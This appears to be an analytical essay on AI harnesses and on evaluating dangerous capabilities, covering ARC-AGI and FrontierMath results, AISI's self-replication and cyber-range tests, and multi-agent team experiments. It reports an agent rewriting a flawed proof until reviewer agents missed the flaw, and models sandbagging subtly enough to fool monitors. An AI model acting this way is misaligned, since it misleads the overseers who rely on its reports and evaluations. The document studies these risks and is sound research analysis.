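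Land combines complete attempts at a puzzle rather than specialised abilities. He tried dividing the work into separate stages for identifying objects, identifying the transformation and solving the puzzle, but the stages passed information on badly and the attempts became more alike. Giving the models hints or detailed instructions on how to think also made results worse on the hardest puzzles. All 29 attempts failed on a puzzle that needed at least four linked inferences about shapes resembling spaceships. The judges assembled a correct answer from several wrong ones only once. These results give little support to the idea that a chain of specialised stages can make up for a model's inability to link steps.

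The size of the gain is also somewhat uncertain. Land ran the system only once on each set, because a full run cost about $2,400, and the official run could not use the tool that let models test and repair their programs.

Days after ARC Prize announced Land's result, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think scored 84.6 per cent, up from 45.1 per cent for an earlier preview. Land had submitted his system in mid-December, so more time separated the two results than the announcement dates suggest, but his lead was still brief. He had expected this, and wrote that better models would narrow the gap between a harness and the best single model inside it.

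### The AI co-mathematician

FrontierMath is a collection of very difficult mathematical problems from the research organisation Epoch AI. Tier 4, the hardest part, originally had 50 problems that professors and postdoctoral researchers designed as short research projects. Two are public, so scores were based on the other 48.

*AI co-mathematician* (Zheng, von Glehn and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google system that organises Gemini models into something like a research group. A mathematician talks to a project coordinator agent, which helps define the question and divides the project into workstreams. Each workstream has its own coordinator, which can assign literature searches, programming and proofs to other agents. The agents share files and messages, and the system keeps a record of failed attempts. Reviewer agents check the work, and all of them must approve a report before its workstream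 can finish. The system uses standard commercial models without any special training.

The mathematician Marc Lackenby used the system on an open question from the Kourovka Notebook, a collection of problems in group theory. A reviewer agent found a gap in the system's proof. When Lackenby read the rejected version, he thought its strategy was clever and realised he knew how to fill the gap. The system then wrote up a complete proof, which is an impressive result for the combination, though Lackenby was an essential component of it.

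For FrontierMath, Zheng and colleagues ran the system without human help, giving it a single goal, to solve the problem, and a limit of 48 hours. Epoch entered the problems and collected the answers itself, so the developers never saw them. The system solved 23 of the 48 problems, or 48 per cent, compared with 19 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro, the model it mostly uses. The 23 included three that no previously tested system had solved, but the system missed two that others had solved.

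Two problems from an internal test show what the harness contributed. On a tiling problem, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Deep Think both tried a purely theoretical solution, while the co-mathematician turned the central question into a large logic problem and gave it to a standard solver. On another problem, the co-mathematician found the exact wording of theorems in published papers, while the models without access to the literature tried to apply more general theorems.

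Part of the 29-point gain may reflect more computation. Epoch's usual harness limits how much text a model can generate, but the co-mathematician had no such limit. A better comparison would have given Gemini 3.1 Pro the same budget for repeated attempts. Zheng and colleagues also found that an agent that couldn't repair a flawed argument occasionally rewrote it until the reviewers no longer noticed the flaw.

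In September, OpenAI claimed that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on Tier 4, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. The problems had changed since the co-mathematician scored about half that. The changelog of Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) records that Epoch corrected 12 Tier 4 problems and removed seven in June, leaving 43. Two of these are public, according to systems-analysis.ru, so 97.6 per cent means 40 of the other 41.

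The co-mathematician failed 25 of the original problems. If all 19 of the corrected or removed problems were among those failures, and it would have solved every corrected one, its score would be 35 of 41, or 85 per cent. That is a rough upper limit, so the corrections might explain a large part of the difference from Astra, but probably not all of it. Scores generally rose on the new version, and Digital Applied (2026) put Claude Fable 5 at roughly 88 per cent as early as June.

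OpenAI, which funded FrontierMath, also had unusual access to the original problems. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* says that the company had 28 of the 48 Tier 4 problems and their solutions. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25 per cent of those and 55 per cent of the ones Epoch had withheld, so there was no sign that access had helped it. This is mildly reassuring about OpenAI's models in general, but the comparison did not include Astra.

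### Different ways to absorb a harness

The strongest evidence for absorption is Astra's score in the Standard harness. It doubled the previous record of 30.2 per cent, set by Claude Opus 5 in July, without retained reasoning or compaction. Astra wrote its notes in an algebraic shorthand that recorded where objects were, how they interacted and which moves to make next. It kept these records unaided, though a programmer could have built a component to do so.

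Retained reasoning and compaction, by contrast, have only moved to the provider's side of the API. They are still part of a harness, but OpenAI now maintains them. The same may be true of Deep Think. Google could have trained the network to find better answers directly, or the product could generate many attempts and choose among them, much as Land's system does. Customers can't tell which from the answer. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper points out more generally that a model may use its own tools behind the API, where testers can't see them.

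A similar doubt applies to OpenAI's mathematical results. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* suggests that OpenAI's scores for older models may have differed from Epoch's because OpenAI used a more powerful internal harness, more computation or a different set of problems. When a company's model outscores someone else's harness, the model may therefore have been running in an undisclosed harness of its own.

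Models can also write parts of a harness. ARC Prize tested Astra in another setup, PRO-LONG, which let it run code. For a maze game with guards, Astra wrote a program to find routes, then added one for combat and one to predict patrols. It also wrote a program that compared its predictions with what happened on the screen. The code still ran outside the network, but no programmer had to decide which components the game needed.

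Higher scores may also come from training on similar puzzles. In one test, Gemini 3 Deep Think's reasoning matched numbers to colours the way ARC puzzles do, although nobody had told it the code. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper takes this as a strong sign that the model's training included plenty of ARC data. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* raises the same possibility for Opus 5, which Anthropic developed after the ARC-AGI-3 format became public. On Witness, a private collection of similar games, Opus 5 improved much less over Opus 4.8 than it had on ARC-AGI-3, and it did worse than Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. If Opus 5 was trained on similar games, the training seems to have helped more with individual rules than with combining them.

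### New models with new harnesses

The opposite reading is that every new model benefits from a harness again, and there is plenty of evidence for it.

| Model | Test | Simpler setup | With added harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | ARC-AGI-2 | 53% | 73% (Land's system, with two other models) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | FrontierMath Tier 4, original version | 19% | 48% (AI co-mathematician) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | ARC-AGI-3, public games | 13% | 38% (retained reasoning and compaction) |
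| Claude Opus 5 | ARC-AGI-3 | 30% | 100% (NVIDIA's AVO) |
| GPT-6 Astra | ARC-AGI-3, semi-private games | 63% | 99.9% (Provider Adapter) |

The most dramatic gain is for Opus 5, which scored 30 per cent in ARC Prize's results. In August, NVIDIA (2026) announced that its Agentic Variation Operators (AVO) system had taken the model to 100 per cent. Inc. Russia describes AVO as a harness with improved memory management and a supervisor that redirects the agent when it gets stuck or repeats earlier work. Strands Agents, an open-source toolkit, later reported 99.95 per cent for Opus 5 in its own harness. Both of these higher scores are the developers' own claims. ARC Prize's result is for semi-private games, which outsiders can't normally run, so the scores before and after may not cover the same games. But if they are even roughly right, a harness had brought an older model to the top of the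 scale about two weeks before Astra's release.

The table shows no sign that harnesses help newer models less, though the tests differ too much to establish a trend. Land's prediction of a narrowing gap is also hard to test when scores are near the top of the scale. His system eliminated about 42 per cent of GPT-5.2's errors, a gain of 20 points. If it eliminated the same share of Deep Think's errors, the score would rise from 84.6 to about 91 per cent, a gain of only six or seven points.

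Extra components can also be useless. ARC Prize reports that one of the prize-winning entries in a 2026 ARC-AGI-3 competition scored highest with all of its extra components switched off. Land had a similar experience with staged instructions. A harness seems to help most when it provides something the model plainly lacks, such as a memory of its own reasoning or a way to run a long calculation.

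A harness can greatly improve a current model's results, but its lead over the next model seems short-lived. Results from the best harnesses are therefore useful, alongside those from plain models, for predicting what AI systems will soon be able to do. This supports the modest claim for compositional models, which concerns what developers can already build. It gives much less support to the idea that Land's panel of judges or Google's hierarchy of coordinators will still be in use in a few years.

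A clearer answer would require running the same model with and without a harness, on the same problems and with the same budget. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, provides a suitable test of 68 unsolved problems. A computer can check the proofs, and every model has a budget of $300 per problem. Astra scored 3 per cent, which leaves plenty of room for a harness to improve the score.

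## Dangerous capabilities tested part by part

Developers build harnesses to join capabilities, while safety evaluators often divide a dangerous capability into parts, test each part, and infer how close a model is to having the whole capability.

One reason to test the parts separately is that the whole task may be too dangerous to try. For example, it would be unsafe to test whether a model can spread across the internet by letting it try. Another reason is that success may be too rare to measure. If a task has four stages and a model has a 10% chance of passing each, it will complete the task about once in 10,000 attempts. An evaluator would need thousands of expensive runs to see one success, but a few dozen runs at each stage would probably show that the model can sometimes pass each one.

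### RepliBench

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, uses this approach to study self-replication, in which an AI system makes copies of itself that run on other computers. AISI treats the skills involved as precursor capabilities, meaning abilities that a system would need before people could lose control of it. Its benchmark, RepliBench (2025), tests these skills with 20 tasks.

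AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives results for 11 of the 20. They fall into four groups: obtaining a model's weights, obtaining computing power, getting a copy of the model to run on it, and keeping that copy running. A model's score is its success rate across the tasks, and AISI normally gives each model ten attempts at each task. The best model of early 2023 scored less than 5 per cent. By summer 2025, two models had scored more than 60 per cent.

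AISI nevertheless judged that models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions. The tasks are simplified versions of what a system would have to do, and a real attempt would require completing several in sequence without anyone noticing. The best models also did well on the early stages, such as obtaining computing power, but struggled to start copies and keep them running.

Like the total score in Hendrycks and colleagues' definition of AGI, the average hides these weak parts. Suppose a model's success rates in the four groups were 90, 80, 40 and 30 per cent. The average would be 60 per cent, but the chance of passing four tasks in a row, one from each group, would be under 9 per cent if the results were independent. A rise from 5 to 60 per cent is good evidence that the parts are improving, but it doesn't mean that models are 60 per cent of the way to replicating themselves.

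The score also measures what a model can do when a tester asks. AISI had no evidence of models spontaneously trying to replicate when it published the report.

### A 32-step network exercise

AISI tests hacking skills both separately and in combination. Its narrow tasks each test one skill in a self-contained setting. Its cyber ranges are simulated networks in which a model has to carry out a long attack by itself. One range, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps, and AISI estimates it would take a human expert about 20 hours.

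In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the exercise, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. It finished in three of ten attempts. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* added results for GPT-5.5 and a newer version of Mythos Preview.

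The chain formula $p^k$ converts these results into a success rate per step, if all 32 steps are equally hard and independent. The last column shows the per-step rates that fit the results at 95 per cent confidence, since ten attempts is a small sample.

| Model | Attempts finished | Implied success per step | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | – | up to 96.4% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April | 3 of 10 | 96.3% | 91.9–98.7% |
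| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 96.3% | 91.9–98.7% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | 98.4% | 95.9–99.6% |

On this calculation, raising the success rate of each step by about two percentage points doubles the success rate of the whole. The uncertainty ranges for the two versions of Mythos Preview overlap, so these counts alone can't prove that the newer one is better. Further evidence comes from a second test range, "Cooling Tower", which the newer version completed in three of ten attempts and the April version never completed.

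However, the steps were evidently not equally difficult, and the early ones seem to have been easier for the April version of Mythos Preview than the later ones. If each step had a 96.3 per cent chance of success and an attempt ended at the first failure, the average attempt would complete about 18 steps, and the average unfinished attempt about 12. The model averaged 22 steps across all its attempts. Its three finished attempts account for 96 of its roughly 220 steps, so the seven unfinished ones averaged about 18.

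The results for Opus 4.6 point the same way. If every step were equally hard, an average of 16 steps would imply a 95.3 per cent chance of success at each one, and the model should have finished about one attempt in five. It finished none. That would happen by chance about 9 per cent of the time, but a hard stretch late in the exercise would also explain it.

A model would have a 30 per cent chance of completing a 32-step task if 31 steps were certain and one had a 30 per cent chance, or if every step had a 96.3 per cent chance. The difference matters for forecasting because in the first case a single improvement could take the model from 30 per cent to near certainty, while in the second it would have to become more reliable across all the steps. In the first case, a defender would also know which step to guard.

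The steps are probably not independent either. A model that misunderstands the network at the start may fail several later steps as a result, while information found early can make several later steps easier. Models can also retry steps. AISI allowed them up to 100 million tokens (short pieces of text) per attempt, and Mythos Preview was still making progress near that limit. The 96.3 per cent is therefore closer to the chance of eventually completing a step than to the reliability of a single action, and it depends partly on how many tokens the tester allows.

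### High scores on the parts

AISI's narrow tasks include six that it estimates would take an expert eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, with only 2.5 million tokens for each. Even the newer version failed four of its ten attempts at the 32-step exercise, with 40 times as many tokens available. Nearly perfect scores on substantial separate tasks evidently don't guarantee success on a longer one.

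Part tests can also rank models differently than the ranges do. In July 2026, AISI reported on an open-weight model, which anyone can download. It performed about as well as Opus 4.6, from February, on narrow tasks, but was closer to Opus 4.5, from the previous November, on the ranges. AISI estimated that the model was four to seven months behind the leading models. An evaluator who had run only the narrow tasks would have put the gap at four months and thought the model more dangerous than the ranges suggest.

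The Trends Report contains a similar example from biology. Models could find the separate DNA sequences for a laboratory design in online databases, but they struggled to complete the design from start to finish.

But the 32-step exercise covers only part of a real attack. The model starts with access to the network, no defenders respond to it, and actions that would set off an alarm carry no penalty. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended networks once it has access, but can't be sure whether it could attack well-defended ones. AISI plans to add active defences to later exercises.

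### Why multiplication can underestimate the whole

So far, whole tasks have been harder than their parts suggest. In a safety test, it is more worrying to judge a whole task harder for an agent than it is, and evaluators have made that error too. In 2024, researchers at Google DeepMind proposed a milestone method, which divides a task into ordered stages, starts an agent at the beginning of each, and multiplies the success rates to estimate the rate for the whole task. Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, checked the method on ten harmless tasks that agents could sometimes complete, so that they could compare the estimates with the true rates. They ran each complete task and each milestone 100 times, mostly with GPT-4o.

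When Højmark and colleagues counted a run as successful only if the agent passed every milestone in order, the estimates were good, and the true success rate fell outside the 97.5 per cent confidence interval for only one of the ten tasks. When they counted any run that ended with the right answer, the method underestimated the success rate, and the true rate fell outside the interval for seven tasks. Agents were reaching the answer by routes that the milestones didn't include. The researchers had chosen highly sequential tasks, which should favour the method, and they expect the problem to be worse for tasks like repairing a large program, where there are many reasonable places to start.

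They found even larger underestimates with another DeepMind method, in which an expert chooses among an agent's suggestions at each step. The method uses the expert's help to estimate the agent's chance of success at each step, but its formula never gives more than 50 per cent, even if the agent's first suggestion is right. An agent that needed no help on a ten-step task would get an estimated 1 in 1,024 chance of completing it.

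Multiplying success rates can also be misleading when the successes share a cause. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple case. Suppose a hidden condition lets a model pass every milestone in one session out of ten, and none in the other nine. Separate tests of two milestones would show a 10 per cent success rate on each, and multiplying these would give a 1 per cent chance of passing both. The true chance is 10 per cent, because the model passes both whenever the condition holds. With four milestones, the estimate would be too low by a factor of a thousand.

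### What forty failures can rule out

Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues mainly ask what an evaluator can conclude when a model never succeeds. Their example comes from the DeepMind work, in which two early Gemini models each made ten unguided attempts at each of the four milestones in a self-proliferation task. Each model failed all 40 attempts.

Forty failures don't prove that a model is incapable. If its chance of passing each milestone were 8.8 per cent, it would still fail all 40 attempts about 2.5 per cent of the time, so the evaluator can't rule out that pass rate at 97.5 per cent confidence. At that rate, the chance of four successes in a row would be $0.088^4$, or about 1 in 16,600, but a deployed agent might make enough attempts for even that small chance to matter.

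The result depends on how much progress the agent loses when it fails. If every failure sends it back to the beginning, the test record is enough to show that the risk of completing the task stays below 1 per cent for 169 attempts at individual milestones. A computer-assisted proof extends this to 185. If the agent instead keeps every milestone it has passed, the limit is ten attempts, because it can achieve the four successes it needs one at a time, with any number of failures between them. The scores alone don't show which of these cases applies, so the same test results can support very different claims about safety.

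This result is elegant and makes a neglected feature of the environment measurable, but its assumptions are demanding. The agent must have no alternative route and no way to skip a milestone, and an agent that reaches a milestone by itself must be no more likely to pass it than one the tester placed there. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues say that the tests don't check this last condition, and that it can fail if attempts share a hidden cause or the agent improves between them.

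### Necessary parts and sufficient parts

The three assumptions of a compositional model support the conclusion that a capability is possible because its parts already exist. Safety evaluators often want to draw a different conclusion, that a model lacks a dangerous capability because it lacks one part. For example, they might argue that a model can't replicate because it can't obtain computing power. That argument requires the part to be necessary, which the three assumptions don't establish. A list of abilities can be sufficient for a task even if another combination would also work, and then failure on one item proves little. A model that can't obtain computing power might still replicate if a person provided the computer.

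Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, make this objection to the way AI companies and governments use evaluations. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies catastrophic risks from AI. For a model that already exists, they argue, a test is reassuring only if a model that fails it could not perform the more complex dangerous task. For future models, evaluators look for precursor capabilities as a warning, and this requires more:

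- The precursor must be necessary, so that the dangerous capability can't appear without it.
- The test must measure the precursor, and the evaluators must have drawn out the model's full ability.
- The gap between the precursor and the dangerous capability must be long enough for somebody to notice and stop.

Barnett and Thiergart grant that some abilities predictably come before others. For example, a model will probably manage basic programming before it can write a complicated malicious program. But they say that nobody can yet rigorously justify assuming that a precursor ability is necessary for a dangerous one, because researchers don't understand well enough how abilities arise in training. The two might even arise together, if both result from some third factor.

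AISI's later results make the worry about timing more concrete. RepliBench scores took about two years to rise from under 5 to over 60 per cent, which is reasonable warning. The 32-step exercise went from no completions by any model to six in ten within about a month of published results, and the second improvement came from a newer version of the same model. The chain formula shows why this can happen. A model with a 90 per cent chance of success at each step would finish all 32 only 3 per cent of the time, so evaluators might see excellent results on the parts and almost complete failure on the full task shortly before models begin to complete it.

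### How evaluators answer

Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) offer the most developed reply to Barnett and Thiergart in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, although they didn't write it as a response. The team came from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, and from AISI, then called the AI Safety Institute. A safety case is a structured argument that a system's risk is acceptable, and industries such as nuclear energy and aviation already use them. The template sets out how a developer could argue that a model is too weak at hacking to pose an unacceptable risk.

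The argument divides the claim that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk into smaller claims. Developers first identify the easiest ways the model could help somebody cause serious harm. They then choose proxy tasks to stand in for the real activity, and use expert opinion or human comparison tests to show that these tasks are good indicators. Finally, they measure the model's performance, alone or with human help. Each inference has a side-claim stating its assumptions, such as that the list of risks is complete or that the tasks are representative. The template also includes "defeaters", reasons why the evidence might not support a claim.

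Choosing the easiest routes partly avoids the need to prove that any particular skill is necessary. If a model can't manage the least demanding way of causing harm, it probably can't manage a harder one. But humans judge which routes are easiest, and AISI observes that AI struggles with some tasks that people do quickly, while easily completing others that people find hard. Barnett and Thiergart think evaluators might be able to justify their assumptions about human misuse, because they only need to anticipate what other people would think of. They see no clear way to do so for an AI acting by itself, which might find a route that no human would consider. Self-replication involves an AI acting by itself, so choosing the easiest routes does less to justify RepliBench than to justify tests of hacking assistance.

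For unforeseen attacks, Goemans and colleagues rely on monitoring after release and a commitment to revise the safety case. This is sensible for a model that a company can withdraw. They acknowledge that an open-source model can't be withdrawn once people have copied it, so its developers need more foresight from the start.

Both groups want assumptions made explicit, but they disagree mainly about what should happen when an assumption is weak. Goemans and colleagues think an imperfect safety case still makes decisions more rigorous. Barnett and Thiergart would require independent experts to review the assumptions and would halt development if the justification were inadequate.

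### Drawing out a model's full ability

Evaluators can answer the objection about elicitation (getting a model to show its best performance) with better experiments. AISI spent two weeks improving a harness and raised a leading model's success rate on a set of cyber tasks by nearly 10 percentage points. The best harness also matched a basic one's score with only about 13 per cent as much text. AISI's *More compute, more capability* (2026) reports that raising the limit on computation changes a model's measured ability, the difficulty of the tasks it can solve and how fast the field appears to be advancing.

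These results show that elicitation can improve and that a test can easily miss an ability. A success proves that a model has an ability under the test's conditions, but a model may fail only because the tester stopped too soon. AISI still uses the limit of 2.5 million tokens on its narrow tasks so that it can compare models over time, and it acknowledges that this understates what they can do. Results under this limit are therefore a poor basis for claiming that a model is safe.

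A model could also underperform on purpose, which evaluators call sandbagging. The Trends Report found that some models can do this when told to, subtly enough to fool automated monitors. AISI had not caught any model sandbagging unprompted. But its detection methods became less accurate when it moved from small models to a larger one using tools on a complex task, and those are the conditions in which evaluators most need to be sure that a failure reflects a lack of ability.

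## Patchwork AGI and experiments on teams of agents

Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) define AGI as a system that can perform any task humans routinely perform. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, they hypothesize that this ability may first appear in a "patchwork AGI", a network of agents none of which has it alone. Most safety evaluations examine one model at a time. This approach suits an AGI that is a single system, but an evaluator who tested the agents in a patchwork AGI one by one might find nothing alarming in any of them.

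A research institute can solve problems that no one scientist could, because its members know different things. Agents could similarly form groups, such as a fully automated firm, or trade with one another in a market where prices direct the work. Tomašev and colleagues trace the idea partly to Drexler's comprehensive AI services, and their own contribution is mainly about safety. A company that deliberately builds a modular AGI can add safeguards as it goes, but if a network of agents becomes generally capable without anyone intending it, people might not notice, and it would be hard to say who was responsible.

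### Uneven skills and shared protocols

The hypothesis starts from the uneven abilities of current AI systems. A model may reason at doctoral level about a hard problem but make an embarrassing mistake on an easy one. Harnesses can add to this unevenness, because one built for legal work may help with contracts but hinder other tasks. Two agents that run on the same model can therefore have different specialties.

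Specialists are useful to one another only if they can communicate. Tomašev and colleagues point to two standards, the Model Context Protocol, which connects models to tools and data, and the Agent2Agent protocol, which lets agents exchange tasks. They suggest that the spread of such standards may matter as much as improvements in the agents' skills. If connecting agents remains difficult, the network stays sparse and general ability arrives later, but if it becomes almost effortless, the network could grow faster than the safeguards around it.

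The change might also be sudden. If somebody introduced an orchestrator that was better at dividing tasks and finding the right agent for each part, the network's abilities would jump even though no other agent had changed. In a compositional model, this would mean that every component already existed and only the integration had improved.

### A financial report by four agents

In Tomašev and colleagues' main example, a user wants a financial analysis of a company, and four agents produce it together because none of them could do it alone. Agent A, the orchestrator, receives the request and asks Agent B to gather material. B searches for market news and the company's official filings. Agent C, which specialises in reading documents, extracts figures such as revenue and net income from the filings. Agent D, which can run code, analyses trends using C's figures and the market news. Agent A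 then combines the results into a summary.

That last claim is true only because the example divides the tools among different agents. One agent with a search engine, a document reader and a code interpreter in its harness could do the whole job, much as the research assistant does with rents in five cities, so the example shows how delegation works but not that it is necessary.

A patchwork of agents is necessary when something prevents a single agent from having all the required capabilities. Tomašev and colleagues mention limited context windows, specialised training data and restricted access to tools. Better models will probably remove some of these obstacles, but restricted access may last longer. A bank might let its own agent read customers' accounts and answer questions about them, but refuse access to outside agents, however capable they are.

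### What a cheaper specialist is worth

The economic argument is that a leading general model is too expensive for most tasks, so businesses choose cheaper models that are good enough. Demand then produces many specialised agents, and much of the progress in AI comes from software that routes work among them. Tomašev and colleagues even call AGI a "state of affairs" in such an economy, where people mainly direct and check the agents' work.

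A small calculation shows when routing pays. Suppose a general agent always succeeds at a cost of $C$, while a specialist costs $c$ and succeeds with probability $q$. If the system tries the specialist first and calls the general agent when it fails, the average cost is

$$c + (1-q)C,$$

which is less than $C$ whenever $c$ is less than $qC$. With a \$10 general agent and a \$1 specialist that succeeds four times in five, the average cost falls from \$10 to \$3. But the system has to notice when the specialist has failed, and the formula leaves out the cost of checking and of passing the work along.

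Those omitted costs weaken one part of the argument. Tomašev and colleagues expect custom models to survive even if leading models become much cheaper, because the custom models might still cost slightly less. Coordination costs could easily cancel out such a small saving. The economic case gives a reason to expect networks of agents to exist, but not to expect them to be more capable than their best members. A company may have a cheap agent write simple letters even though an expensive one would write them better.

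### Recognising a patchwork AGI

A single AGI could in principle reveal itself in a set of standard tests. A patchwork AGI may have no clear moment of arrival, so Tomašev and colleagues propose looking for a network whose agents routinely solve tasks that none of them can solve alone, across enough kinds of thinking to count as general. In practice they would monitor:

- the most complex tasks that the best groups of agents can complete;
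- how quickly new collaborations produce new kinds of ability;
- whether stable clusters of agents form that communicate heavily and persist, which they call "intelligence cores".

They leave open how broad "enough" is. The condition that no agent can solve the task alone is also harder to check than it looks, because a lone agent may fail only for lack of time or tools, as in AISI's tests. Unless researchers rule that out, a group's success is weak evidence that the task required a group. The clusters are similarly weak evidence, because a thousand agents that share a misunderstanding of a problem could also exchange a lot of messages.

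Tomašev and colleagues concede that including people might make the idea of a patchwork AGI trivial, because a network with enough human help can already do nearly anything. They therefore consider how much the people do and who is in charge. If agents set the objectives, coordinate the work and hire people only for narrow expert tasks or physical jobs, the network still counts as a patchwork AGI in a weaker sense. By that rule, the AI co-mathematician's proof for Marc Lackenby doesn't qualify, because Lackenby supplied the question.

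But a narrow contribution can still be decisive, as Lackenby's was. Suppose an automated firm consults a human chemist for an hour a month and would fail without her. Under the rule, the firm's ability would count as artificial, even though one of its essential components is a person. A more informative test for a compositional model would be to remove the people, or hold their help constant, and see what the agents can still do.

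### Single agents and teams under one budget

The most extensive experiment on these questions so far is by Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*. They compared single agents with four kinds of team:

- **Independent:** agents work separately, and the system pastes their answers together without comparing them.
- **Centralised:** an orchestrator assigns the work, checks what comes back and combines it.
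- **Decentralised:** agents discuss the task over several rounds and try to reach agreement.
- **Hybrid:** an orchestrator is in charge, but agents can also message each other.

Kim and colleagues used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, ranging from small ones such as GPT-5-nano to GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The current version of the paper covers six sets of tasks and 260 combinations of model, structure and task set. They kept the prompts and tools the same throughout and matched the total amount of reasoning, so a single agent could take more steps than each member of a team.

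The AI co-mathematician's test did not match budgets in this way. The matching in this experiment may have been imperfect, though, because centralised teams succeeded about as often as single agents overall but had only about a third as many successes per thousand tokens, which is hard to reconcile with equal budgets. Perhaps the matched budget covers reasoning but leaves out some of the messages.

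The table gives average success rates. The changes are relative, so the 80.8 per cent gain in finance is a rise of 28 percentage points.

| Task | Single agent | Best team | Change | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% (centralised) | +80.8% | about 55% (independent) |
| Web browsing | 31.8% | 34.7% (decentralised) | +9.2% | about 21% (independent) |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | 66.4% (decentralised) | +5.6% | about 56% (independent) |
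| Work in a command line | 34.4% | 35.0% (independent) | +1.7% | 27.8% (centralised) |
| Software repair | 52.2% | 51.1% (hybrid) | −2.1% | 44.4% (independent) |
| Planning in *Minecraft* | 56.8% | 34.6% (hybrid) | −39.1% | 17.0% (independent) |

Across all tasks and kinds of team, the average change was −0.3 per cent, but the results ranged from the large gain in finance to a 70 per cent loss in planning.

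### Why finance gains and planning loses

The financial tasks resemble Tomašev and colleagues' example. A single agent searched for news about a merger, looked at some official filings and then moved from source to source without covering any of them in depth. In a centralised team, one agent examined news and regulation, another read filings and a third assessed the effects on the company's operations. The orchestrator combined their findings. Each of the three could start without the others' results, so dividing the work saved effort and added little overhead.

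In the planning tasks, an agent has to make objects in *Minecraft*. To craft a wall from a stone called diorite, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone to the crafting grid and made the wall. A centralised team assigned the recipe lookup to one agent, the inventory to another and the crafting to a third. The lookup was instantaneous and every agent could already see the inventory, so only the third agent had much to do. The messages between agents used up effort that it needed for crafting. Each step also changes what the next one should be, so an agent working from a slightly old description of the grid may act on a situation that no longer exists.

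The contrast comes from whether the task divides into parts that agents can do in parallel. Difficulty doesn't explain it, because Kim and colleagues rate the finance and planning tasks as almost equally complex, at 0.41 and 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Web browsing falls in between. Several agents can search in different directions, which helps when nobody knows where the answer is, but many of the pages they find are of uncertain value and the agents' messages are hard to verify. Decentralised teams gained 3 percentage points, centralised teams gained almost nothing, and independent teams lost about 11 points.

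Kim and colleagues also report that teams do worse when a task involves many tools. They suggest that dividing a fixed budget leaves each agent too little to work out which tool to use and how. Yet decentralised teams beat single agents on the office tasks, which had the most tools (16). Kim and colleagues treat the pattern as suggestive.

More agents also need more turns, meaning exchanges of reasoning and response. The fitted relation for $n$ agents is

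$$T = 2.72\,(n + 0.5)^{1.724}.$$

It predicts about 157 turns for ten agents, whereas single agents averaged 7.2. With the average budget of 4,800 tokens per attempt, a single agent has about 670 tokens per turn, but ten agents would have about 30, a sentence or two at most. Kim and colleagues conclude that a fixed budget puts a hard limit on what a team of more than three or four agents can do.

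However, the limit depends on the token budget. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens for one attempt at its network exercise, about 20,000 times as many as in Kim and colleagues' experiments. Even in Kim and colleagues' test of team size, Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven agents. Their results are good evidence about small budgets but weaker evidence about a company that can afford to run a large team for days.

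### The 45 per cent threshold

Kim and colleagues' best-known finding is that extra agents tend to make results worse once a single agent succeeds more than about 45 per cent of the time. A simple model explains why there might be a threshold at all. Let a single agent succeed on a share $P$ of tasks. Suppose that a team rescues a share $g$ of the tasks the agent would have failed, and spoils a share $h$ of those it would have completed. The team then changes the success rate by

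$$g(1-P) - hP,$$

which is zero when $P = g/(g+h)$. If the team rescues 18 per cent of failures and spoils 22 per cent of successes, it breaks even at exactly 45 per cent. As $P$ rises, there are fewer failures to rescue and more successes to spoil.

On this account, the 45 per cent threshold changes with $g$ and $h$. A better orchestrator would spoil fewer tasks and raise the threshold. In finance, teams must have rescued at least 43 per cent of the failures to reach 63 per cent, so they might have helped even a much stronger agent.

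Decentralised teams did better than single agents on office tasks, although single agents already completed 63 per cent of them. On the command-line tasks, single agents were well below the threshold, but the best teams improved on their score by less than a percentage point, and centralised teams scored almost seven points lower.

The statistical support for the threshold is mixed too. It is calculated by dividing two coefficients in a fitted equation, one of which is indistinguishable from zero. When Kim and colleagues allow for the similarity of results within a benchmark, the term behind the threshold is no longer significant, and they call it a directional pattern. They still describe saturation as their most robust finding, but the baseline coefficient that remains significant shows only that teams do well on the tasks single agents do well on. The two benchmarks in software and command-line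 work provide better support. The threshold fits 15 of their 16 combinations of model and benchmark, though each benchmark used only 20 tasks.

The fitted equation is more useful for choosing a structure than for predicting success rates. Within the kinds of task that Kim and colleagues studied, it picks the best structure for 87 per cent of the combinations they held back. It does much worse at predicting success rates on a new kind of task. A patchwork AGI would have to work across many kinds of task at once, including ones that nobody has measured.

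### What the 17-fold figure measures

The paper reports that errors grow by a factor of 17.2 in independent teams, 7.8 in decentralised ones, 5.1 in hybrid ones and 4.4 in centralised ones. This order makes sense because nobody compares the answers in an independent team, so a mistake by any member goes into the final result. Members of a decentralised team can challenge one another, and an orchestrator can reject a bad result before combining it with the rest.

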